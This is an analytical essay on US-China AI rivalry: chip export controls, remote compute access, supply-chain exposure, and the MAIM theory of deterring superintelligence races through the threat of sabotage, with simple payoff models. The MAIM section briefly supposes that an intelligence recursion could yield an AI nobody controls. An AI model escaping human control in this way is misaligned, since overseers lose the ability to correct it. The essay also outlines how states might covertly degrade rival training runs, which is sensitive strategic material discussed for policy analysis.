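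Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them, without explaining why. Beijing had already blocked many of the deliveries. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

In October 2026 Aqib Zakaria estimated on ChinaTalk's podcast *The Lithography Lever* that China's Chinese-designed chips had the computing power of about one million Nvidia H100s. The H200 has about the same raw processing power as the H100, so the chips Beijing was holding back in Hong Kong equalled more than half that stock. Beijing may want to protect Huawei's sales, avoid a new dependence on American chips, or use the permits to bargain.

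Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries. Zakaria estimates that there are almost another million H100 equivalents in data centers in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using such data centers to get around the chip controls. The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

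Under the rule, exporters need a license to supply a data center anywhere in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to TechCrunch figures in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The rule also covers chips that a data center bought for other customers and later makes available to Chinese ones, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

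Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China," as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year, though Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

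Congress may soon tighten export controls further. Three bills had stalled for more than a year until reports emerged in November that US intelligence had identified a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a Chinese spy. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) covers the claim, which Beijing rejects. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but this one is not yet law.

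The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track or account for advanced chips sent abroad. The Match Act would press US allies to stop selling China most of the DUV machines it can still buy, and would let Washington impose the controls itself if negotiations failed.

The Match Act is the most disputed of the three. China imported about 90 of the better DUV machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of that type. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a think tank, has studied the effects of a ban. He argues on ChinaTalk that at this rate China could approach or match American AI chip production within a decade. On the other side, David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, says in Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their circuits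 any further with the machines they have. A ban would also reduce supplies of ordinary chips for cars and electronics, and push Chinese factories to buy from local toolmakers sooner. Brown and Dai can both be right, since more DUV machines would let China make more chips without making each chip better.

### How soon a cut-off would hurt

A shortage of Chinese transformers delays new American sites, while a shortage of chips limits China's total computing power, no matter how many buildings and power plants it has. Installed equipment in both countries keeps running when supplies are cut off, though China's chip factories and rented computers are partial exceptions.

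| What a rival withholds | First effect | Equipment already in use |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese transformers and batteries | New US sites and repairs wait, sometimes for years | Keeps running |
| Foreign AI chips | China's total grows only as fast as its own output and smuggling allow | Keeps running |
| Foreign HBM | Output of Chinese accelerators drops once stockpiles run out | Keeps running |
| Servicing of chipmaking machines | Machines wear out and yields drop | AI chips keep running, but chip factories slow down |
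| Rented computing power abroad | Chinese customers lose access once the provider complies | Keeps running, but for other customers |

Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts. Without their makers' help, the machines could degrade and eventually fail, according to Goujon and colleagues. The first version of the Match Act would have banned that help, but the current version only requires companies to get American permission to provide it. In early 2025, foreign toolmakers argued that Chinese engineers trained on the machines would take over the work anyway, and that the makers would no longer be able to see what Chinese factories could do. Neither side can prove its case until someone tries a full ban.

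Rented computing power can be cut off faster than any other supply, because the cut-off takes effect without waiting for equipment to break or stocks to run out. If Zakaria's estimates are right, Chinese companies could lose access within a few months to almost as much computing power as all the Chinese-designed chips in China provide. They might keep some of that access by renting through other companies to hide their identity, just as they used resellers to copy the answers of American models.

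The controls on finished chips have been in place long enough to have measurable effects. American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data center infrastructure in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters at a time, while Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions because they lacked computing power.

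Chip controls have held China back but not stopped it. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by only three to fourteen months on a combined index of more than 50 tests. Goujon and colleagues attribute this small gap partly to better algorithms and partly to smuggled chips, foreign data centers and the copying of American models. The Indian Express reports that a recent study found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models suggesting that developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips.

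The United States also cannot gain new leverage by withholding the best chips, because China has already lost legal access to them and has organized its industry to manage without them. China could still lose access to rented computers, new DUV machines, servicing and smuggled chips. It has used less of its own leverage, and has suspended its ban on selling several metals to the United States. It could also restrict the magnets, tungsten and molybdenum that foreign companies need to build chipmaking equipment, so each country's controls can damage the other's suppliers.

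### The H20 and fears of a remote switch

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for location tracking on exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator did not show an altered part or publish any test results.

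As with Chinese transformers, the fact that a function could be hidden in the H20 does not show that the chip contains one or that the US government asked for one. Nvidia had the same commercial reason as Chinese exporters not to risk having a back door confirmed.

The H200 rules created another opportunity for tampering, because the chips had to pass through the United States for testing before they went to China. The tests were supposed to check performance and security, but a buyer could reasonably suspect that an American laboratory might also alter the chips. There is no public evidence that this happened.

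Location tracking, at least, was once only suspected and is now becoming policy. Nvidia and other companies had warned Congress that tracking chips was untested and perhaps impossible. Eastland reports that around the beginning of December, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American auditors where the processors are. Tracking chips does not shut them down, but it could help an attacker by revealing where a company keeps them. A maker that can require one kind of monitoring software might also later require another.

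China has also responded by removing foreign technology from sensitive systems. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign ones. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 on an order for state-owned companies to replace foreign office and business software by 2027.

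These measures reduce the opportunity for American tampering, but they also serve Beijing's aim of finding customers for Huawei. Beijing has let some private companies buy H200s, so it evidently does not consider every Nvidia chip too dangerous to use. Replacing foreign chips also leaves China with less computing power as long as SMIC cannot make enough domestic ones. Chinese servers may still contain other foreign parts, such as ASPEED's management chips.

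### American intelligence operations in China

The best evidence of American penetration comes from NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the agency. In March 2014 The New York Times and Der Spiegel reported that, according to the documents, the NSA had broken into servers at Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen. The agency wanted to find out whether Huawei worked with the Chinese military, and to learn enough about Huawei's equipment to spy on the foreign customers who bought it.

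These NSA documents are stronger evidence than a victim's accusation because the agency wrote them for its own staff. But they are more than a decade old, and Huawei has had strong reason to rebuild its security since. They show that the NSA could once get into the company that now designs China's main AI chips, but not that it still can.

China's most detailed recent accusation came in October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center. The center distributes the official time to users such as power, communications and financial networks. The ministry said the attackers started in 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from employees' phones, and later used 42 hacking tools against the center's network.

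The target makes sense for either spying or sabotage, since errors in a shared clock can disrupt many systems at once. But the evidence comes from Chinese state bodies, which have an interest in answering American accusations with their own, and the US government has not confirmed the attack. The claim is therefore weaker than those based on the Snowden documents. It would still be wrong to dismiss it merely because it comes from a rival intelligence service, since American agencies are also interested parties when they accuse China.

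The third kind of evidence concerns human spies. In May 2017 The New York Times, citing unnamed current and former American officials, reported that China had killed or imprisoned as many as 20 CIA sources between late 2010 and the end of 2012. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed the sources or China had broken into the CIA's secret communications system.

The losses show that the United States once had a substantial network in China and that Chinese counterintelligence could destroy it. They reveal little about the network today, and nobody outside government can tell how far the CIA has rebuilt it. None of these three cases involved an AI data center or the theft of a Chinese AI company's secrets.

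### Why published cases cannot settle the comparison

American agencies publish details of Chinese intrusions because owners of power grids and water systems need to know what to look for, and because prosecutors have to present evidence in court. Private security companies, such as the ones that tracked Volt Typhoon's relay network, publish their findings partly to attract customers. The same agencies classify their own operations because an exposed operation usually stops working.

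China publicizes some American operations, but its government controls what most victims can say and may prefer to hide a breach that would embarrass it. The Huawei operation became public through a leak, and the CIA's network became public because it collapsed. Outsiders are therefore more likely to hear about American operations that went wrong than about those that succeeded.

Counts of published cases can mislead when one country's intrusions are more likely to be exposed than the other's. Suppose the US and China have each carried out 50 serious intrusions against the other. If 20 percent of the Chinese intrusions become public but only 2 percent of the American ones do, the record will contain ten Chinese cases and one American case. A reader who sees only those cases cannot tell whether China carried out ten times as many intrusions or its intrusions were ten times as likely to be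 exposed.

Volt Typhoon's access to American utilities is well documented, and that remains true whatever the NSA is doing in China. But the lack of similar documented intrusions into Chinese utilities does not show that they are secure.

### Power, sites, permits and law

China will have far more spare electricity than the United States. Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 it could supply 280 gigawatts of data centers running American hardware, more than twice the projected American figure. They expect coal plants to provide much of this at first, since most of China's now run well under half the time. Even if Chinese AI chips remain 2.5 times less efficient than American ones, the supply would support as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of American equipment. Chips are much scarcer than electricity. If each of 6 million Ascend chips needed two kilowatts, including cooling,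 they would use 12 gigawatts, about 4 percent of the available power.

Spare power stations do not help a data center if an attacker destroys its only transformer. China could probably replace that transformer faster than the United States could, although no published comparison of repair times confirms this.

After an attack, a Chinese site may get replacement power equipment sooner than an American one but wait longer for chips. Destroying a cluster equal to 100,000 H100s would eliminate a third of one percent of the 30 million H100 equivalents that Zakaria credits to the United States, but 10 percent of the million in Chinese-designed chips. If imported and rented chips bring China's total to three million, the loss would still be more than 3 percent. In peacetime, the United States could also order replacements from Taiwan, while China would have to find them at home or on the black market.

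Nobody has published a good comparison of how concentrated the two countries' sites are. China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centers across all its regions by mid-2024, according to a count by the intelligence firm Strider Technologies and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, reported in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (Antonio-Vila, 2025). The count does not show how many sites are running or how large they are. Spreading computers across the country protects ordinary services from a single attack, but a company cannot easily train its best model on hundreds of small clusters, so the few sites capable of the largest training runs matter most in both countries.

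American sites are easier to study from public records than Chinese ones. Companies building data centers often have to file air pollution and electricity plans, which help neighbors judge the effects but can also show an attacker where the generators are. A permitting law signed on December 3, 2026 speeds up federal reviews and limits who can sue, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law may get sites and replacement power lines built sooner, but it does not make the filings secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that China can plan large projects centrally, with less public argument. China's secrecy is also limited, because cooling equipment is visible in satellite images and the Strider count shows that outsiders can find many of the sites.

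The two governments also have different powers over their companies. Beijing can demand that companies help with intelligence work, and it kept hundreds of thousands of H200s from entering the mainland. Washington can regulate chips far beyond its borders, but American companies can publicly oppose its rules. In 2025, Nvidia led the lobbying that removed an earlier chip bill from the defense package. China's powers make it easier to order companies to replace a risky supplier or share spare parts after an attack. But a bad order can hurt every company at once, as a ban on foreign chips would if Chinese factories could not meet demand.

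### The two countries compared

The confidence levels below describe how well public evidence supports each entry. Low confidence means the true exposure could be much larger or smaller than it appears.

| Kind of exposure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment and materials | Relies on China for batteries, rare earths and some large transformers (high for batteries and rare earths, medium for transformers) | Makes most of its own (medium) |
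| AI chips | Relies on Taiwan, which China could blockade (high) | Cannot legally buy the best chips and makes too few of its own (high) |
| Memory, chipmaking machines and design software | Relies mainly on allies, whose suppliers need some Chinese materials (medium) | Relies on the United States and its allies, but is replacing some suppliers (high) |
| Computing power rented abroad | No comparable reliance on a rival's permission (medium) | Could lose nearly as much as its own chips provide (medium) |
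| Altered components | Many possible routes, but no confirmed sabotage device in an AI data center (low) | Foreign chips are a possible route, but nobody has published proof of a back door (low) |
| Penetration of infrastructure | Chinese state hackers had lasting access to several networks (high) | The NSA once got into Huawei; its current access is unknown (low) |
| Penetration of AI companies | Insider theft and hacking attempts, but no confirmed theft of leading model weights (medium) | No well-documented public case (low) |
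| Loss of one large site | Small share of all chips, but power equipment is slow to replace (medium) | Larger share of all chips, which are hard to replace; power equipment is probably faster (low) |
| Public information about sites | Permit files reveal useful details (medium) | Fewer public details, but outsiders can find many sites (low) |
| Government power over companies in a crisis | Broad export powers, but companies can resist new rules (high) | Can block purchases and demand cooperation (high) |

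## Why unequal exposure is said to prevent deterrence

A supply cut-off can slow a country's AI projects, but it would not quickly stop a model already in training. To do that, a rival has to sabotage the project. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the best-known theory of how the threat of sabotage could prevent conflict.

### The case for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could copy them, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint, because they would be too weak to enforce it. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) breaks the argument into three claims and two conclusions. The first claim is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops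 superintelligence alone. Chinese leaders would be acting on that expectation, so they might resort to sabotage even if the technology later proved less powerful than they had feared.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a country could suddenly lose power even though American and Chinese AI companies are only months apart, because a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems do all AI research themselves. They call this process an intelligence recursion. It might also produce an AI that nobody controls, which would give even American allies a reason to stop it. They say most projections allow months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would leave a rival time to act. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days or weeks, in which case a rival that waits for the recursion to begin will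 be too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, and are defending a theory he helped write. They argue that sabotage would be feasible because the data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but the work would slow it down in the race.

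Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe increasingly severe steps a state could take against a rival's AI development. It would start with espionage to learn how far the rival has got. It could then turn to covert sabotage, using an insider or a hacker to degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power systems, and after that physically destroy the data center. In the worst case, it might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

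These threats could start a conflict. A state that misjudged its rival's progress might attack too early, and the victim might mistake the attack for the start of a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose that governments tell one another which activities would provoke which response, build data centers far from cities and make them more transparent to rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. *Refining MAIM*, from the research nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a version in which each country also limits its own AI development. All of this requires each side to see what the other is doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

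Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Each act of sabotage would slow that state down and force it to divert money from research to protection. If it kept going and refused to negotiate, its rivals would also learn that it meant to dominate them. They present MAIM as a way to gain some years, until states can agree on limits and verify them.

### Deterring a race and deterring sabotage

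In nuclear deterrence, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state attacks first to stop a project it fears. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. They point out that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, since a developer who expects sabotage has a reason to hold back even if nobody could prove who did it.

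Harris and Harris are more concerned with deterring the sabotage itself, so they want attacks to be traceable. In *Securing Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Edouard Harris said that a data center cannot stop a cruise missile, but the United States would see who had fired it and could retaliate. But he thinks a hostile state could currently pay somebody to carry out a cheap attack and then deny involvement.

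| | Deterring a bid for superintelligence | Deterring sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Main advocates | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Harris and Harris |
| Unwanted act | Racing to superintelligence | Attacking or secretly disrupting an AI project |
| Threat | Sabotage will stop the project | The victim will retaliate |
| Need for attribution | None | Essential |
| Effect of weak American security | Gives the United States a reason not to race | Makes attacks on the United States cheaper and harder to trace |

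Under MAIM, a poorly protected American data center is therefore useful because it helps to restrain the United States, whereas Harris and Harris argue that it invites attack.

Harris and Harris also want a different outcome from Hendrycks and Khoja. If the United States undertakes a national superintelligence project, Harris and Harris want it to delay China's progress, secure the American labs, and then build superintelligence from a position of strength. Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defense. The disagreement is only partial, because Harris and Harris write that better intelligence about Chinese AI might give the United States the option of not building superintelligence at all.

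It is unclear how well American threats of retaliation work now. Jeremie Harris complained on The Cognitive Revolution that American governments had let China get away with hostile operations because they feared nuclear escalation, so another attack appears to carry no penalty. Hendrycks and Khoja's essay contains a partial counterexample. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Such threats may deter the worst attacks but not theft or quiet intrusion. China may also not yet have had a reason to black out the grid.

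### Stealing the work, then sabotaging the lab

In the scenario that most worries Harris and Harris, China uses sabotage to win the race:

1. An American lab gets noticeably close to superintelligence.
2. China sees this and copies what it needs to reproduce the work.
3. China sabotages the lab, probably in a way that it can deny.
4. China gives the stolen technology to its leading AI companies, which finish first.

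National security professionals told Harris and Harris that this was "a very real possibility." Some of the security specialists they interviewed, including former NSA officers, went further and considered theft and sabotage the most likely outcome of the current course. If they meant more likely than not, that is a strong claim. Once an American lab is close, China still has to copy the work, stop the lab and finish first. If each step has an 80 percent chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, China completes all three only about half the time:

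0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

The copying is plausible given what insiders say about security at AI companies, although no one has publicly confirmed that China has taken a leading model's weights. The sabotage could be subtle. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, Jeremie Harris described a scenario in which a sabotaged training run just seems full of bugs, so engineers look for their own mistakes while China catches up.

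Finishing first may be the hardest step, because Chinese companies have much less computing power. Suppose the American lab needs one more month on 500,000 chips. A Chinese company with 100,000 equally good chips would need five months for the same work, so the sabotage would have to delay the American lab by more than four months. A few weeks of unexplained bugs would be too short a delay, but destroying equipment that takes six months to replace would be enough, unless the lab could move to another site.

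Edouard Harris counts four or five superintelligence projects in the United States. If the others were only slightly behind the leading one, China would have to stop them as well, and failures at several companies in the same month would no longer look like accidents.

The scenario is a problem for MAIM even if it is less likely than some of the specialists think. Deterrence requires the rival to know about the danger, and a state that plans to steal has to hide it. China would have a reason to let the American lab continue, since each month of progress would make the stolen copy more valuable, and the United States would get no warning to stop.

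### What Harris and Harris say about the imbalance

The claim that deterrence must wait until the United States repairs the imbalance combines several remarks by the Harris brothers, each about something narrower.

Harris and Harris expect a race in which the United States and China sabotage each other's AI projects, and say that this could lead to a "potentially unstable" equilibrium. They cite MAIM and private correspondence with Hendrycks, but they do not say that unequal exposure would cause the instability. They also write that the United States has no real lead until it secures its labs, but that remark is about theft, since a lead is worth little if China can copy the work.

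On The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris discussed whether the United States could trust China and said that the American ability to monitor events there was terrible. He called the situation "profoundly asymmetric" and one of the first things to fix. Later, on Chinese access to American infrastructure, he said "you can't live in a world where China holds you for ransom" without doing the same in return. He said the lack of a similar American option was "a giant problem" and "should be a priority to fix."

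These are the brothers' clearest statements that the imbalance needs repair, but neither is about MAIM. Edouard Harris also immediately softened the second, saying that the United States could do some things in retaliation but "we're not where we need to be." By his account, the American threat exists but is too weak. He added that major powers keep the peace by threatening to retaliate rather than by actual defense, and compared them to gangs in Chicago.

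When the host, Nathan Labenz, asked about MAIM, Edouard Harris praised it for recognizing that the United States would have to disrupt rival projects, but he raised an objection unrelated to the imbalance. As he understands MAIM, data centers need security that a government can overcome but nobody else can. Intelligence professionals had told the brothers that nobody can set security so precisely. States train and equip the groups that work for them, so a hired group can do almost everything a state can.

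### The argument in numbered premises

Together, MAIM and the Harris brothers' remarks suggest this argument:

1. A state will hold back from a bid for superintelligence only if it expects a rival to stop the attempt.
2. To stop the attempt, the rival has to notice it in time and be able to disrupt it.
3. China can do both to the United States.
4. The United States cannot reliably do both to China.
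5. The threat of sabotage therefore restrains the United States but not China.
6. The United States also cannot deter China from using its access, because it may be unable to identify the attacker or to retaliate in a way that China fears.
7. Threats of sabotage therefore cannot keep the peace until the United States reduces its own exposure and gains a comparable hold over China.

The first two premises summarize MAIM, and the claims about what each country can do come from the Harris brothers. The conclusions in steps 5 and 7 are a reconstruction.

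The opening premise is too strong, because a government might also hold back for fear of losing control of a superintelligent system, which Harris and Harris consider a real danger. The argument requires only the weaker premise that fear of sabotage is the main restraint on a government that thinks it can control such a system.

The claim that China could disrupt an American project is reasonably well supported. Chinese hackers have had lasting access to American utilities, professionals think cheap physical attacks would work, and American companies announce where they are building. But China might not want to use its best access on an AI company. Edouard Harris told The Cognitive Revolution that China could switch off American grids during an invasion of Taiwan. If China revealed that ability earlier to stop a training run, the United States would start looking for the same intruders everywhere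 else.

The claim that the United States cannot do the same to China is harder to assess, because little is public about American operations in China. Jeremie Harris says that states reveal only the smallest capability that will achieve the desired effect, so nobody knows the upper limit of what China can do. By the same reasoning, the upper limit of what the United States can do is not publicly known either.

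The conclusion combines two remedies, a greater American ability to disrupt Chinese projects and better protection for American data centers. If China does not fear sabotage, only the first would change that. Better protection might prevent theft and attack, but it would not give China a reason to stop racing.

### A model with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the threat of sabotage could restrain one country and not the other. All of its numbers are invented for illustration. A state that races gains *G* if it succeeds and loses *C* if its rival sabotages the project. The chance that sabotage stops the project is *p*, and holding back is worth zero. On average, racing is then worth

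(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*.

Racing pays when (1 − *p*)*G* exceeds *pC*, so the threat of sabotage deters a state only if

*p* > *G* ÷ (*G* + *C*).

With *G* = 10 and *C* = 5, the threshold is 10 ÷ 15, or about 0.67. Suppose *p* is 0.8 for an American project and 0.4 for a Chinese one.

| Country | Chance that sabotage stops the project | Expected gain | Expected loss | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
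| United States | 0.8 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | −2 |
| China | 0.4 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 | +4 |

The United States does better by holding back and China does better by racing, so the threat deters only the United States. This result depends on *G*, the value of success. Harris and Harris think superintelligence could give its owner a permanent advantage. If *G* were 45 instead of 10, the threshold would be 0.9 and neither country would hold back.

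The chance of stopping a project is the chance of noticing it in time multiplied by the chance that the sabotage then works. Suppose sabotage works 80 percent of the time in both countries. If China notices every American bid but the United States notices only half of the Chinese ones, *p* is

1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the United States and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for China.

The threat would therefore deter only the United States even if American and Chinese data centers were equally fragile. This version of the argument does not depend on Chinese transformers, and it fits Jeremie Harris's complaint that the United States has poor visibility into China. He expects visibility to get worse as companies learn to train models across many smaller sites, which satellites may miss.

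Inspections could reduce this difference, but Harris and Harris say the technology to verify an agreement is years away. One idea is to seal AI chips in enclosures that reveal tampering. The experts they consulted doubt that these could withstand a government with full control of the chips and plenty of time. Edouard Harris would still spend a few billion dollars on verification in case it works.

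In the model, each government acts on what it believes *p* to be. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, a policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the general point that a threat works only through the target's perception of it. Secret access is therefore a poor deterrent. If the United States could stop a Chinese project 80 percent of the time but China believed the figure was 40 percent, China would race anyway and probably lose.

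### When the other country races anyway

The model so far values holding back at zero, which is too optimistic if the rival carries on. Suppose China races, succeeds 60 percent of the time, and costs the United States 10 when it does. Holding back is then worth −6 to the United States. If an American success would prevent a Chinese one, racing is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × (5 + 0.6 × 10) = −6.8.

If one country is hard to deter, the other becomes harder to deter too. Holding back is still better, but only slightly. The threshold for deterring the United States rises from 0.67 to 0.76, so a slightly more confident American government would join the race.

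Theft pushes the United States the other way. Suppose that China, having copied an American project before stopping it, can finish 90 percent of the time instead of 60. For the United States, racing is now worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × (5 + 0.9 × 10) = −9.2.

Holding back is still worth −6 to the United States, because it gives China no new American work to copy. If the United States races, China's chance of success rises to 90 percent, and racing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5 to China instead of 4. Theft therefore gives the United States more reason to stop and China more reason to continue. But this will influence the United States only if the people in charge take theft seriously, and Harris and Harris think that most lab executives underestimate what foreign spies can do.

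### Hidden attacks, reassurance and access that may not last

Difficulty identifying the attacker does little to change a state's decision about whether to race, because a data center without cooling stops working no matter who broke it. But sabotage can deter only if the developer realizes it was sabotage. If engineers blame a ruined training run on bugs, they will fix the code and try again, and their government will see no reason to expect more attacks. Covert attacks, an early step on MAIM's escalation ladder, can therefore delay a project without deterring anyone.

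Attribution matters much more when the aim is to deter sabotage. Suppose China would gain 4 from a successful attack and lose 10 from American retaliation. It benefits on balance only if the chance of retaliation is below 0.4. If China hides its role well enough to lower that chance to 0.1, its expected gain is 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 3. If better American security raises the chance to 0.6, China can expect to lose 2. For this reason, the Harris brothers call for defenses that expose the attacker.

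To deter, a threat must also come with reassurance that the target will escape punishment if it complies, as Perry World House explains. Harris and Harris want a national project to disrupt Chinese AI efforts from its first day, which would make that reassurance hard to believe. Suppose the United States could stop a Chinese project 80 percent of the time, but inflicted the same damage whether or not China was racing. Racing would be worth −2 to China, and holding back would be worth −4 because China would suffer the damage with no chance of success. China would therefore race, even though the United States had gained the leverage that Jeremie Harris wants.

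If a state expects to lose its access soon, it has a reason to attack early. Suppose an American success would cost China 10, and an attack would cost it 2 in retaliation and other consequences. The American project has a 50 percent chance of getting close enough to succeed unless China stops it. China can currently stop it 80 percent of the time, and a successful attack ends it for good. Attacking now has an expected cost to China of

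2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 10 = 3.

If China waits, it has to attack only if the project gets close. That has an expected cost of

0.5 × (2 + 0.2 × 10) = 2,

so China is better off waiting. But suppose new American security measures will soon cut its chance of stopping the project to 40 percent. Waiting then costs

0.5 × (2 + 0.6 × 10) = 4,

and China does better to attack now. Hendrycks and Khoja have a similar worry about countries with weak AI programs, such as Russia, which might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models.

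## Whether deterrence needs equal exposure

According to the argument reconstructed above, the United States must reduce its own exposure and gain comparable leverage over China before threats of sabotage can keep the peace. These two changes have opposite effects in the model with invented numbers, where a country gains 10 if it races successfully and loses 5 if its rival stops the project. A country therefore holds back only if its rival's chance of stopping it is above 0.67.

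| Situation | Chance that China stops a US project | Chance that the US stops a Chinese project | Value of racing: US | Value of racing: China | Who holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.4 | −2 | +4 | United States |
| US protects its data centers | 0.4 | 0.4 | +4 | +4 | Neither |
| US gets better at stopping Chinese projects | 0.8 | 0.8 | −2 | −2 | Both |
| US does both | 0.4 | 0.8 | +4 | −2 | China |
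| Both very exposed, unequally | 0.95 | 0.7 | −4.25 | −0.5 | Both |
| Both equally exposed, but too little | 0.6 | 0.6 | +1 | +1 | Neither |

The last two rows show that equal exposure is neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence. Each country has to be exposed enough to be deterred, and if both are, a large gap between them does not weaken deterrence.

Harris and Harris want both repairs, which would leave the United States free to race while China holds back. That suits their plan to build superintelligence from a position of strength, but it would reverse the imbalance rather than remove it, and Chinese strategists could then make the same complaint that the Harris brothers make now.

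The threshold also depends on how likely each country is to succeed if nobody interferes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can race or pause, and includes the gap between them because a leader may pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners. To add this to the model here, suppose an undisturbed project succeeds with probability *s*, and failing without sabotage costs nothing. Racing is then worth *s*(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC*, and a country holds back if

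*p* > *sG* ÷ (*sG* + *C*).

If a chip shortage cuts China's chance of success, *s*, to 0.5, the threshold for deterring China falls from 0.67 to 0.5. If *s* is below one in three, even the starting chance of 0.4 is enough. The United States may therefore need less ability to disrupt Chinese projects than China needs to disrupt American ones. Theft has the opposite effect, because stolen American work raises *s*.

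### The dispute over missile defense

American and Soviet strategists faced a similar problem in the 1960s. A country that trusted its defenses against incoming missiles could attack without fearing retaliation. Its rival would then have reason to build more missiles, or to fire first in a crisis. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each country to two defended sites, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. Supporters of missile defense thought it wrong for a government to leave its own people exposed on purpose. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

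*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. A first strike pays only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*,

where *π* is the chance of destroying the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the cost of acting. Suppose *D* is 100 and *I* is 10. A country with a 10 percent chance of a successful first strike needs a prize above 1,000, and a country with a 2 percent chance needs one above 5,400. If the prize is 500, neither attacks, although one is five times as likely to succeed as the other. A shield that caught most of the surviving missiles might raise *π* to 0.5. The threshold would then drop to 120, and an attack would pay.

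Nuclear deterrence worked despite a good deal of inequality between rivals, but a strong defense could upset it. Shielding a country's cities takes away its rival's ability to retaliate. A shield around missile silos instead preserves the country's own ability to retaliate.

The disagreement about hardening data centers is partly about whether they are more like cities or missile silos. Under MAIM they are like cities, because their exposure restrains their owner. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, treats them more like silos. He argues that MAIM reverses Cold War logic, since peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a first strike. He would hide, disperse and defend AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain from attacking it, and keep a wide range of tools for retaliation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026),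 in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict.

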